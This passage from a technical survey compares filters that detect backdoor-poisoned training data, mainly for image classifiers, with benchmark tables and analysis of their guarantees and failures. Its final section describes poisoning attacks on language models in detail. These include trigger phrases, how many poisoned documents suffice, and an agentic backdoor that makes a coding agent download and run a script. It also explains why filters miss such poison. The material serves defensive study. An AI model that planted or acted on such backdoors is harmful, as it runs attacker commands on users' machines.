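Class imbalance can undermine any detector that compares an image with the rest of its class. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure imbalance as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. They made versions of CIFAR-10 with ratios up to 200, most with one large class and nine equally small ones. In their main tests, the attacker relabeled images from the small classes as members of the large one.

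RPP scores each image separately. It adds random noise to the image three times, records the largest change in any class probability each time, and averages the three results. Like STRIP and PSBD, RPP flags stable images, so a low score is suspicious. Setting the cut-off requires about 100 trusted images but not the poison rate. On one data-centre graphics card, training the network on CIFAR-10 took about ten minutes, and scoring 50,000 images would take about 14 more.

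The statistical guarantee on false positives comes from a simple counting argument. If a new clean image resembles the n trusted ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. With n = 100 and a target rate α of 5%, RPP sets the cut-off at the sixth-lowest trusted score, and a new clean image falls at or below it with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, the false positive rate is at most

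α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee assumes that the network treats the new image like the trusted ones. This holds for images outside the training set, and Lin and colleagues confirmed the limit on such images. But a filter has to inspect the images the network trained on. The network probably gives more stable predictions for these, which would make clean images look poisoned. In tests on the inspected CIFAR-10 data, the false positive rate was between 5.9% and 29.6%, so the limit offers little protection when filtering training data.

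Lin and colleagues also certify detection for triggers above a certain size. They measure the trigger δ by the square root of its summed squared pixel changes, ‖δ‖, and state that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample if

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and p is the probability the network gives the triggered image of being in the target class. ζ is an upper limit on the image's score, set to the cut-off. p̄ is an upper limit on the probability that the image without the trigger is classified as the target class after noise is added. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and p̄ = 0.05, the required size is about 1.6.

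The proof supports a weaker claim. It shows that a triggered image's score is at least

p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ)

RPP's proof puts a lower bound on a triggered image's score. Because RPP flags low scores, guaranteeing detection would require an upper bound. The proof therefore shows that RPP can flag a triggered image only if the trigger is large enough, but not that it will flag every trigger of that size. The calculation also requires the trigger and the target class, which a real defender doesn't know.

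The certificate contains no term for class imbalance. Lin and colleagues tested it at imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 10, 100 and 200, with triggers of size 0.8 or more, and measured recall between 90.4% and 99.9% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't guarantee these results. Recall was much lower for some other attacks, such as ISSBA (52% at a ratio of 100) and Adaptive-Blend (42% at a ratio of 200).

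### The same attacks, side by side

The table combines the benchmarks from the SCR and RPP papers for six attacks on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate, both in percent. The last column shows BadNets at an imbalance ratio of 100, and all other results are for balanced classes. The first four rows are detectors based on overfitting or on changing what the model can learn. "Missed" means SCAn didn't identify the target class.

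| Detector | Benchmark | BadNets | Blend | SIG | ISSBA | WaNet | Adaptive-Blend | BadNets, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | RPP | 86.4 / 3.9 | 90.2 / 10.3 | 85.1 / 8.3 | 52.8 / 3.5 | 78.6 / 8.2 | 50.2 / 3.9 | 0 / 0.2 |
| ASSET | RPP | 89.9 / 17.8 | 83.1 / 16.0 | 86.7 / 20.0 | 91.2 / 8.8 | 93.0 / 11.7 | 80.3 / 10.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Confusion Training | RPP | 93.9 / 8.7 | 95.2 / 6.3 | 92.0 / 19.6 | 95.2 / 11.0 | 92.6 / 9.5 | 86.7 / 6.5 | 0 / 14.0 |
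| Confusion Training | SCR | 95.2 / 4.0 | 100 / 1.0 | 99.4 / 3.3 | 98.2 / 1.9 | 96.8 / 3.2 | 0 / 5.6 | – |
| Spectral Signatures | RPP | 93.1 / 5.6 | 91.8 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 20.1 | 45.5 / 4.2 | 59.6 / 8.8 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 29.7 / 5.3 |
| Activation Clustering | RPP | 97.8 / 2.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 78.9 / 10.4 | 51.2 / 7.0 | 23.1 / 10.6 | 88.0 / 9.3 | 39.2 / 0.4 |
| STRIP | RPP | 98.5 / 10.3 | 84.4 / 15.6 | 94.3 / 22.1 | 48.6 / 19.7 | 13.3 / 29.9 | 87.6 / 20.5 | 49.5 / 22.4 |
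| RPP | RPP | 98.5 / 5.9 | 98.8 / 6.1 | 98.5 / 3.2 | 94.6 / 7.7 | 93.7 / 6.5 | 89.0 / 10.4 | 100 / 9.2 |
| SPECTRE | SCR | 94.8 / 0.1 | 99.8 / 0 | 99.8 / 0 | 80.4 / 1.0 | 53.6 / 2.4 | 83.4 / 0.2 | – |
| SCAn | SCR | missed | 96.4 / 0 | missed | 95.9 / 0 | 90.0 / 0 | missed | – |
| Beatrix | SCR | 62.4 / 3.9 | 96.2 / 4.7 | 99.4 / 2.7 | 87.9 / 3.2 | 58.4 / 4.6 | 40.8 / 3.7 | – |
| PSBD | SCR | 100 / 11.3 | 91.8 / 21.3 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 100 / 13.5 | 99.0 / 22.7 | 90.4 / 21.5 | – |
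| SCR | SCR | 98.2 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.1 | 100 / 1.7 | 100 / 1.4 | 99.9 / 1.4 | 98.6 / 3.6 | – |

On BadNets and Blend, the older detectors do about as well as the ones that use special training. They do worse on ISSBA and WaNet, whose triggers are subtle and spread over the image. In Lin and colleagues' tests on those two attacks, Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and STRIP found 13% to 60% of the poison, while ASSET and Confusion Training found more than 90%. SCR and RPP, which don't use special training, did at least as well as ASSET and Confusion Training on both attacks.

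All three overfitting-based methods found none of the poison at an imbalance ratio of 100. At that ratio, the large class has 5,000 images and the other nine have 50 each, so a model that always predicts the large class is right for 92% of the clean images. The target class was also the large class, so being easy to fit was a poor sign of poisoning. Lin and colleagues say this is why Confusion Training failed. Its later rounds keep the samples with the lowest loss, which would mostly be clean images from the large class. Lin and colleagues didn't retune any of the older methods for imbalance, so those methods might have found some of the poison with different settings.

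### Why studies disagree about the same detector

Confusion Training found 87% of the Adaptive-Blend images in one benchmark and none in the other, possibly in part because the amount of poison differed. Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the dataset for this attack, while Lin and colleagues specify only that each attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The poison rate clearly matters for SCAn, which found every BadNets image at a 10% rate in Li and colleagues' tests of PSBD but missed the target class at the 1% rate Yang and colleagues used.

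PSBD's results depend on the poison rate too. Its recall against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet was 96% when Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, but 4% when Yang and colleagues poisoned 1%. A lack of trusted images can't explain this drop, since PSBD had about 6,000 in Yang's test and 5,000 in Li's. The size of the trusted set does make a large difference for other detectors, such as Confusion Training.

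A high poison rate can also make a good ranking look useless. On Tiny-ImageNet at a 10% rate, Li and colleagues report recall of about 48% for Spectral Signatures and 52% for SPECTRE on six different attacks. Both detectors probably separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, even though they flagged half of the dataset and random flagging would also give about 50% recall. The target class contained 10,000 poisoned images and only about 450 clean ones, so half of it is 5,225 images. A detector that flags that many has a recall of 47.8% if it includes all 450 clean images and 52.2% if it flags only poisoned ones, which matches the published figures. Spectral Signatures removed the clean images first because they had become the unusual ones.

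A filter's settings and the information it is given in advance matter just as much. SPECTRE's recall on BadNets was 95% in both Li and colleagues' tests and Yang and colleagues' tests. Its false positive rate was 45% in Li's tests but 0.05% in Yang's, where it was given the target class and the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender doesn't know.

Researchers also choose which attacks go into an average, and they usually test a detector of their own. PSBD ranked first in its own paper, which included one clean-label attack among seven. It ranked sixth of nine in the SCR paper, where four of the 12 attacks were clean-label and PSBD failed on three of them. Cognitive Distillation did well in its original tests, but Li and colleagues measured an average recall of 50% on GTSRB, with 18.5% false positives. SCR and RPP also lead their own benchmarks, so their results deserve caution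 until others test them.

### Choosing a filter

Overfitting-based detection is most useful to a defender who has no trusted samples and fairly balanced classes. HARVEY and Telltale had high recall under those conditions without an estimate of the poison rate. Spectral Signatures and UltraClean need such an estimate, and Activation Clustering needs the poison to be a minority of its class. Neither benchmark includes HARVEY or Telltale, so nobody can yet rank them directly against SCR or RPP. The overfitting approach can still work when classes are moderately imbalanced, since HARVEY removed every backdoor tested on GTSRB, where the largest class has about ten times as many images as the smallest.

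SCR looks like the better choice when the defender has 30 reliable images per class and the attacker probably chose a single target class. It has higher recall and fewer false positives than Confusion Training in the same tests, and the defender can train one ordinary network of almost any design. If one class is much larger than the others, a method that tests each image separately, such as RPP, is safer, although it may discard a large share of the clean data. If the attacker may have chosen several target classes, SCR's screening becomes unreliable, and Confusion Training is more suitable because it tests each class on its own.

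A defender who can tolerate more false positives could combine detectors that rely on different signals. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found none of the poison from the Adaptive-Blend and BPP attacks, but PSBD found more than 90% of it. For the SIG attack, Confusion Training found 99% and PSBD almost none. Removing every image that either detector flagged would have caught at least 90% of the poison in each of the 12 attacks, but would also have removed up to 31% of the clean images. On CIFAR-100, the combination would still have missed 44% of the images poisoned by WaNet, because Confusion Training found none of them and PSBD found 56%.

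## When the backdoor does not stand out

Early-loss filters and HARVEY assume that a network finds the backdoor easier to learn than the real task. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that most data filters depend on this assumption, including many that never look at the loss. Cognitive Distillation looks for images in which the network relies on few pixels, which works if the trigger is a simple substitute for the object. Other filters look for predictions that stay the same under a disturbance, which works if the network has overfitted to the trigger. The paper puts Confusion Training in this group because that method's wrong labels disturb the network itself.

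### Backdoors that depend on the real task

Two kinds of attack break the assumption that the backdoor stands out. In an all-to-all attack, each patched image gets the label of the next class, so a patched frog is labeled "horse" and a patched horse is labeled "ship". In an untargeted attack, each patched image gets a random label, because the attacker only wants the model to give wrong answers.

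With a single target class, the patch alone predicts the label. In an all-to-all attack on ten equally common classes, the patched images are spread evenly over ten labels, so a network that uses only the patch can do no better than a loss of −log(1/10), or 2.3. The network has to recognise a frog before it can label the patched image "horse", so it can't learn the backdoor before the real task. In an untargeted attack, the loss on patched images stays near 2.3 until the network memorises them one by one, so a filter that removes low-loss samples would keep them.

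Hou and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet and tracked the first ten epochs. With a single target class, attack success rose quickly to almost 100%. In the all-to-all and untargeted versions, it stayed below clean accuracy, and the network relied on much more of the image. The region it used for a BadNets image had a size score of 174 with a single target class and over 500 in the other versions. Clean images also scored over 500.

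The table shows recall in their tests on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate.

| Attack | Labels on patched images | Attack success, no defence | Activation Clustering | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One target class | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets | Next class | 83.4% | 0.04% | 4.1% | 100% |
| BadNets | Random | 92.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| WaNet | One target class | 97.8% | 90.4% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
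| WaNet | Next class | 87.9% | 0% | 12.0% | 95.8% |
| WaNet | Random | 75.6% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 80.5% |

The low figures for Confusion Training conflict with the 86.6% recall that Qi and colleagues measured on an all-to-all attack. Qi and colleagues poisoned 1% of the dataset, while Hou and colleagues poisoned 10%. The higher rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Confusion Training found at least 98% of the poison in seven of the eight single-target attacks that Hou and colleagues ran at 10%. A few of Hou and colleagues' results are also suspect. For the all-to-all version of ISSBA, they list the same recall and false positive rate, to two decimal places, for Confusion Training and another detector, which looks like a copying error.

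Their results for ABL don't fit the argument well either. ABL isolates samples by early loss, so by that argument all-to-all attacks should defeat it. Yet after ABL's unlearning, the seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 56% to 94% without a defence, and clean accuracy was at least 86%. Three ordinary single-target attacks succeeded 65% to 85% of the time against ABL. It isn't clear which images ABL isolated in these runs, but slow learning of the backdoor evidently didn't make the defence useless.

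### How FLARE reads every layer

Most representation-based filters use only the network's last hidden layer. Hou and colleagues found that the layer where poisoned and clean samples separate depends on the attack. For all-to-all BadNets, the two groups were distinct in the middle layers but mixed again in the deeper ones. For all-to-all WaNet, they were hard to separate in most layers.

FLARE therefore collects evidence from every layer. It trains an ordinary network on the suspect data and needs no clean reference set. Each layer produces many feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. FLARE converts every number to its density on a bell curve with that feature's usual mean and variance, then keeps only the lowest density in each map. If a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the values 0.2, −0.5 and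 3.0 have densities of about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.004, so FLARE keeps 0.004. Each image then has a list of densities for its most unusual responses, one per feature.

FLARE then compresses these lists and clusters them. It measures the stability of a cluster C as

κ(C) = λ_end − λ_start

where λ is a density level, the inverse of the distance between neighbouring points. The cluster first appears at λ_start and breaks into smaller clusters at λ_end. Poisoned samples share the trigger's features, so they should form a tight group that holds together over a wide range of densities. FLARE splits the dataset into two clusters and flags the more stable one.

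Clean classes also form tight groups in the last layers, where the network separates classes such as frogs and trucks. FLARE removes layers from the end, one at a time, until the larger cluster's stability passes a threshold, which suggests that the clean samples have merged into one group. Without this step, the false positive rate in one test rose from 0% to 20%.

Across 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE's recall was at least 95.8% except on untargeted WaNet, and its false positive rate never exceeded 0.3%. On unpoisoned datasets, it flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10, about five images, and 2.9% of Tiny-ImageNet. Nearly 1,000 poisoned images from untargeted WaNet remained in the data, but the attack succeeded only 1.8% of the time after retraining.

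Hou and colleagues ran these tests themselves, in favourable settings. The lowest poison rate they tried was 2%, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Stability thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03 worked well, but at 0.04 FLARE flagged 34% of the clean images in a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 it flagged 41% in an all-to-all attack. As with HARVEY's settings, a defender can't tune this threshold against an unknown attack.

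### Cover samples

An attacker can also hide a backdoor with only one target class by adding cover samples, which are correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. In Qi and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend each used 150 poisoned images, with 150 cover samples for Adap-Patch and 300 for Adap-Blend.

If a share p of the images with the trigger have the target label, the lowest average loss the network can reach on the poisoned ones without favouring them over the cover samples at the expense of overall fit is

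−log p

For an ordinary patch attack, p is 1 and the loss can fall to zero. For Adap-Patch, p is 1/2 and the loss stops at 0.69, and for Adap-Blend, p is 1/3 and it stops at 1.10. Both values are above ABL's usual threshold of 0.5. To go lower, the network has to memorise individual images, as it does with difficult clean ones, so the early drop in loss disappears.

The backdoor can still work, partly because both attacks use a weaker trigger in the training images than at test time. A network that gives the weak trigger only moderate weight may respond strongly to the full-strength trigger.

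TaCT, the partial backdoor, uses cover samples differently. The attacker puts the trigger on automobiles and gives them the target label, but also puts it on dogs and horses and leaves their labels unchanged. The network can fit all of these images with one rule that requires both the trigger and an automobile. As in an all-to-all attack, it has to learn part of the real task first.

Cover samples also affect filters that examine representations. Because the trigger no longer determines the model's output by itself, it has less influence on the representation, and poisoned images move closer to clean images of the target class. The next table shows recall on the three attacks in Qi and colleagues' tests, at poison rates between 0.3% and 0.5%.

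| Detector | TaCT, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | TaCT, GTSRB | Adap-Patch, GTSRB | Adap-Blend, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 25.3% | 1.1% | 51.6% | 98.7% | 64.7% | 43.4% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 77.8% | 90.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 94.2% | 98.3% |

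SPECTRE did well on CIFAR-10 but found nothing on GTSRB, although it was given the true number of poisoned samples for both. Activation Clustering and SCAn detected the poisoned samples only for the TaCT attack on GTSRB.

ABL failed against all three attacks on CIFAR-10. It raised Adap-Blend's attack success from 84.8% with no defence to 95.1%, probably because it had isolated mostly clean images and unlearned those.

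Confusion Training did much better because it doesn't depend on the network learning the trigger first. However, it found none of the Adap-Blend poisoned samples in a later test by Yang and colleagues.

In Hou and colleagues' test on Adap-Patch at a 10% poison rate, FLARE had a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 1.05%. This leaves about 395 poisoned images undetected. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, 52 remaining Adap-Patch images were enough for an attack success rate of 98.5%, so FLARE's high recall doesn't establish that it would stop the attack.

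### Very few poisoned samples

A low poison rate makes even a simple, constant trigger harder to learn, because fewer poisoned images reinforce it. At a 10% poison rate, a training batch of 128 images contains about 13 poisoned ones. At 0.1%, only about one batch in eight contains any, and the network sees 50 poisoned images per epoch of CIFAR-10.

Qi and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 10% for most attacks. They couldn't test every attack at the lowest rates, because ISSBA stopped working below 1% and WaNet below 2%. Confusion Training found nearly all of the poison in most cases, but at 0.1% its recall fell for SIG, Dynamic, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. It still did about as well as SPECTRE and SCAn, the strongest of the other detectors, or better.

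A large dataset makes low rates more practical for the attacker. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), prove that for certain simple classifiers, an attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of poisoned samples is at least on the order of

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. The proof assumes that the trigger activates a feature that is never active in ordinary data. The formula doesn't include the number of clean samples, so if the owner collects ten times as much clean data, the attacker can use the same number of poisoned samples, and the poison rate falls by a factor of about ten.

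The face-recognition attack poisoned about 50 of 600,000 images, or roughly 0.008%. A filter that caught all 50 but had a false positive rate of 1% would also flag about 6,000 clean images.

### Flooding the filter with copies

An attacker can also try to hide an easily found backdoor by including other samples that are even easier to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against an attacker who replaces some clean images with copies of a single airplane photograph. The network fits the copies very quickly, so they can displace poisoned samples from the low-loss group that HARVEY trains on.

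The backdoor's target class was also "airplane" in one version, but "automobile" in the other. Each cell below gives the range over six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

| | F1 | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 71.5%–85.4% | 0.5%–1.2% | 93.1%–94.0% |
| Copies in the target class | 52.8%–66.0% | 0.6%–2.6% | 90.4%–92.3% |
| Copies in another class | 66.1%–72.2% | 0%–0.7% | 88.1%–90.9% |

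F1, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 53% and 72%, almost entirely because of false positives. Judging from the published figures, HARVEY flagged about 8,400 clean images in the worst case, WaNet with copies in the target class, compared with 2,386 without the copies. It missed only about 190 of the 5,000 poisoned images, too few for the WaNet attack to work.

The attack therefore made the model less accurate but did not produce a working backdoor. The filter caused only part of the lost accuracy, because the copies had already replaced useful images, and some of the false positives were presumably copies that the model didn't need. Still, someone who only wanted to damage the model could exploit a filter this way. Removing exact duplicates before scoring would stop the simplest version of the attack, but an attacker could crop or recolour each copy slightly.

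### Natural shortcuts

Ordinary datasets contain patterns that resemble triggers. If many of the horse pictures come from one photographer and carry the same watermark, the network can learn to associate the watermark with horses. It can also learn to associate open water with ships. Near-duplicates get a low loss because the network trains on almost the same image several times per epoch, and a class with an unmistakable shape gets a low loss because it is easy to learn. An early-loss filter may flag any of these samples, just as Cognitive Distillation picked out blond hair and heavy makeup in the celebrity photographs.

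Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that better scoring can't fully solve this problem, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network towards "cat". Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and an unpoisoned dataset could contain many of them.

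They also found that adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as a tennis ball, even though nobody had planted that trigger. Earlier researchers had found that antlers work similarly for "deer" on CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either pattern without changing the training data, so a filter would have no poisoned samples to find.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack, and that an attacker can try to violate it. Methods that rely on poisoned samples having distinct representations fail against attacks that blend them in, and methods that rely on the trigger being small fail against large, natural-looking triggers such as the hat. Some defences assume that poisoned samples don't help the model on clean data, but a clean-label attack can make that false. Others offer guarantees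 if the real task depends only on features that appear in many samples, but real datasets also contain rare examples that a model needs.

The argument implies a lower limit on false positives when an attack imitates natural data. Suppose 0.5% of an honest dataset consists of cats in hats, and an attacker could have produced exactly the same dataset by pasting the hats on. A filter can't distinguish two identical datasets, so it flags the same images in both cases. If it would catch 90% of the attacker's images, it must also discard 90% of the honest ones. On the honest dataset,

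false positive rate ≥ recall × share of samples with the feature

which is 0.9 × 0.5%, or 0.45%. The overall rate is low, but the model loses nearly all of its cats in hats. If the feature appeared in 10% of the honest data, the same recall would require a false positive rate of at least 9%.

For a trigger that never occurs naturally, the share is zero and the limit disappears. Pan and colleagues had this case in mind when they argued that a perfect detector should exist. The two arguments are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on how unusual the trigger is. Outside information can also help determine whether a feature was planted or occurs naturally. For example, the image sources might show that one contributor supplied all the images with hats.

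### When filtering and robust learning are equivalent

Manoj and Blum prove that, under certain conditions, training a classifier that resists triggers is nearly the same problem as filtering out poisoned samples. They consider two classes and an attacker who adds mislabelled samples with a trigger. The defender knows the full set of patches the attacker might use, and none of these patches changes an input's true class.

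They measure a classifier h by its robust loss:

average over samples (x, y) of [1 if some allowed patch makes h(patch(x)) ≠ y, otherwise 0]

The classification of a frog image counts as correct only if the classifier still recognises the frog under every allowed patch. A classifier that passes this test must call a patched frog a frog, so it disagrees with the false label on a poisoned frog image labelled "airplane". This gives an intuition for why a robust learner can help identify the poison.

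The first theorem derives robust learning from filtering when at most a third of the training set is poisoned. If a filter keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the clean samples, with ε at most 10%, and some classifier has a robust loss of roughly ε or less on what remains, the defender can learn a classifier with a similarly low robust loss on new data. The second theorem shows the reverse. If a learning method tolerates a poisoned share of 2α, with α at most a sixth, the defender can use it to build a filter for datasets with a poisoned share of α. The equivalence is only "nearly" exact because of this factor of two.

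Neither theorem sets a minimum false positive rate. The first requires the filter's rate to be no higher than ε but doesn't guarantee that such a filter exists. The filter doesn't have to remove every poisoned sample, only enough for robust training to work on the rest.

The conditions rule out most practical cases. A defender rarely knows the set of possible patches, and minimising the robust loss can take too much computation even when the set is known. The proofs also require the robust loss to have a finite VC dimension, and enough clean data relative to that dimension. Manoj and Blum note that arguments based on VC dimension don't explain how neural networks perform on new data, so their results don't automatically extend to deep learning. Knowing the possible patches is also the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defence needs.

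### Does a hidden trigger make a weak attack?

Defenders can reasonably reply to these exceptions that a trigger too weak to stand out often makes a weak attack. ISSBA and WaNet, for example, both fail at low poison rates. Hou and colleagues' all-to-all attacks on Tiny-ImageNet succeeded only 23% to 49% of the time without a defence, even with 10% of the data poisoned. The same attacks with a single target class succeeded at least 96% of the time.

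Khaddaj and colleagues make a more precise version of this reply. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average output on samples with the feature when k training samples contain it. The output measures how strongly the model favours the correct label in the dataset. Strength is therefore the effect of adding one more example. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more picture of grass changes very little. They propose that a defence should assume the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If it isn't, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a filter has no reason to flag the attacker's feature first.

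This is a sensible way to decide what a filter should look for, but it doesn't protect the model's owner. A planted trigger that works 85% of the time is dangerous even if a tennis ball would work 95% of the time. A sticker may also be easier for the attacker to put on a stop sign than a natural object that fools the model.

The cover-sample attacks are the clearest counterexample to the general reply. With only 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, TaCT and Adap-Patch succeeded almost every time and Adap-Blend 85% of the time, while several detectors found none of the poisoned images. Six of the seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 also succeeded at least 83% of the time. A successful backdoor has to be learnable, as Qi and colleagues assume, but the network doesn't have to learn it before the real task.

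Hiding the trigger has drawbacks for the attacker, though it does not necessarily lower the success rate. Adap-Blend requires control of 450 images instead of 150. TaCT works only on images from the chosen source class, and in an untargeted attack the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. An attacker who can accept one of these drawbacks can defeat a filter that relies only on how quickly the network learns.

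## What carries over to language models

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across billions or trillions of tokens of mostly public web text. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example prompts and answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. An attacker can insert poisoned text into the pretraining or fine-tuning data. The trigger may be a phrase or a file path, and the attacker's chosen answer can be any text, including a command that the user's computer then runs.

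### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

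Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's formula for simple classifiers, which doesn't include the number of clean examples.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and these experiments didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that follows pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through every stage of training. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to train them into agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The trigger was any file path containing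 the word "anthropic", and the response the attacker wanted was a command that downloads and runs a script.

After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model gave that command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered prompts. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. The single-attempt rate is the fairer comparison with image classifiers, whose attack success rates count one prediction per image, though an attacker who needs only one success over many uses would care about the 32-attempt rate.

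In this experiment, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with a weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols. With 2,500 documents, the finished agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the full amount. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model write gibberish but far too few to create a reliable backdoor of this kind.

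Fine-tuning data is also a target. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code through someone else's coding agent. Such a backdoor can be hard to notice at first. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Zhang used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to consult a tool that the attacker controlled, but the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the tool could always return correct answers and the models were rewarded for using it.

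### Why early loss is a weaker signal in pretraining

Filters for poisoned images, such as SCR, Confusion Training and Activation Clustering, examine the data class by class. Web text has no fixed list of classes, so these filters have no classes to examine. A defender could group documents by topic instead, but Hu and colleagues spread their poison over 10,000 topics.

Loss also works differently. An image classifier has one loss per image, while a language model has one per token. The loss of a document with T tokens is usually the average

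−(1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

If a 1,000-token web page contains a 20-token malicious command, and learning to predict the command lowers the model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 0, the page's average loss falls by only 20 × 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.06. That drop is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between pages. Scoring each 20-token stretch separately would keep the drop visible, but it would give every clean page hundreds of chances to cause a false alarm.

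Some poisoned text has a high loss whatever the model learns. In the gibberish attack, the model can learn that random tokens follow the trigger but can't predict which ones. With a vocabulary of 200,000 equally likely tokens, the average loss on the gibberish can't fall below log 200,000, or about 12.2. An early-loss filter would therefore keep these documents, as it would keep images from an untargeted attack. But a filter that removes text with unusually high loss should find them easily.

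Pretraining also gives the defender few measurements of each document's loss. Telltale tracks each image's loss over 120 epochs or more, but Hu and colleagues' pretraining, like much pretraining, used each document once. With a single pass, a document's loss depends heavily on when the model reaches it. The first poisoned documents look ordinary because the model hasn't learned the backdoor yet. A defender can rescore the whole corpus later with saved copies of the model, but this adds a lot of computation. The signal may also be faint, since at Hu and colleagues' lowest poison rate a poisoned document arrived only about once every 50 training steps.

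A small scoring model would take less compute, and HARVEY's recall on images was as high with a small network as with a larger one. That may not hold for text. Hu and colleagues' file-path attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with a 4-billion-parameter model but only 13.1% with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. These rates were measured at the end of the whole training process, so the small model may have fitted the poisoned documents and lost the behaviour later. But if it never learned the backdoor well, it would make a poor detector. The gibberish backdoor worked equally well at all sizes, so whether a small model would suffice probably depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers.

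Many harmless texts are also easy to predict. Software licences, cookie notices and website menus recur almost word for word across the web, and popular articles appear on many sites. A model learns them quickly for the same reason it learns a trigger quickly. Removing duplicates before scoring would help, but standard phrases inside otherwise different documents would remain.

The poisoned documents may have little in common, which gives a filter less to detect. In Hu and colleagues' strongest attack, each was a differently worded piece of prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that mentioned the trigger and the command as if documenting a normal procedure. This worked much better than fake conversations showing the behaviour, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

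### 250 poisoned documents among 100 million

In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 100,000 clean documents. That rate is better than most of the published results on images. Even if the filter caught all 250 poisoned documents, they would make up only about 0.25% of those flagged. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.00025%.

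Deleting 100,000 documents would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, which would hardly affect the model if the deletions were spread evenly. The harm could be greater if most of the documents came from one source, such as the manuals for a particular programming language. Reviewing all 100,000 by hand would take about 1,700 hours at one minute each. A random sample of 1,000 of them would contain two or three poisoned documents on average, and none about 8% of the time.

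The recall that the defender needs depends on how much the attacker plants. If 100 documents are too few for the attack to work, as in the gibberish experiments, a filter facing N poisoned documents must catch at least

1 − 100/N

of them to be safe. That is 60% for 250 documents, 96% for 2,500 and 99.6% for 25,000. An attacker can therefore overcome a mediocre filter by writing more. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need "near-perfect recall", partly because so little poison is enough.

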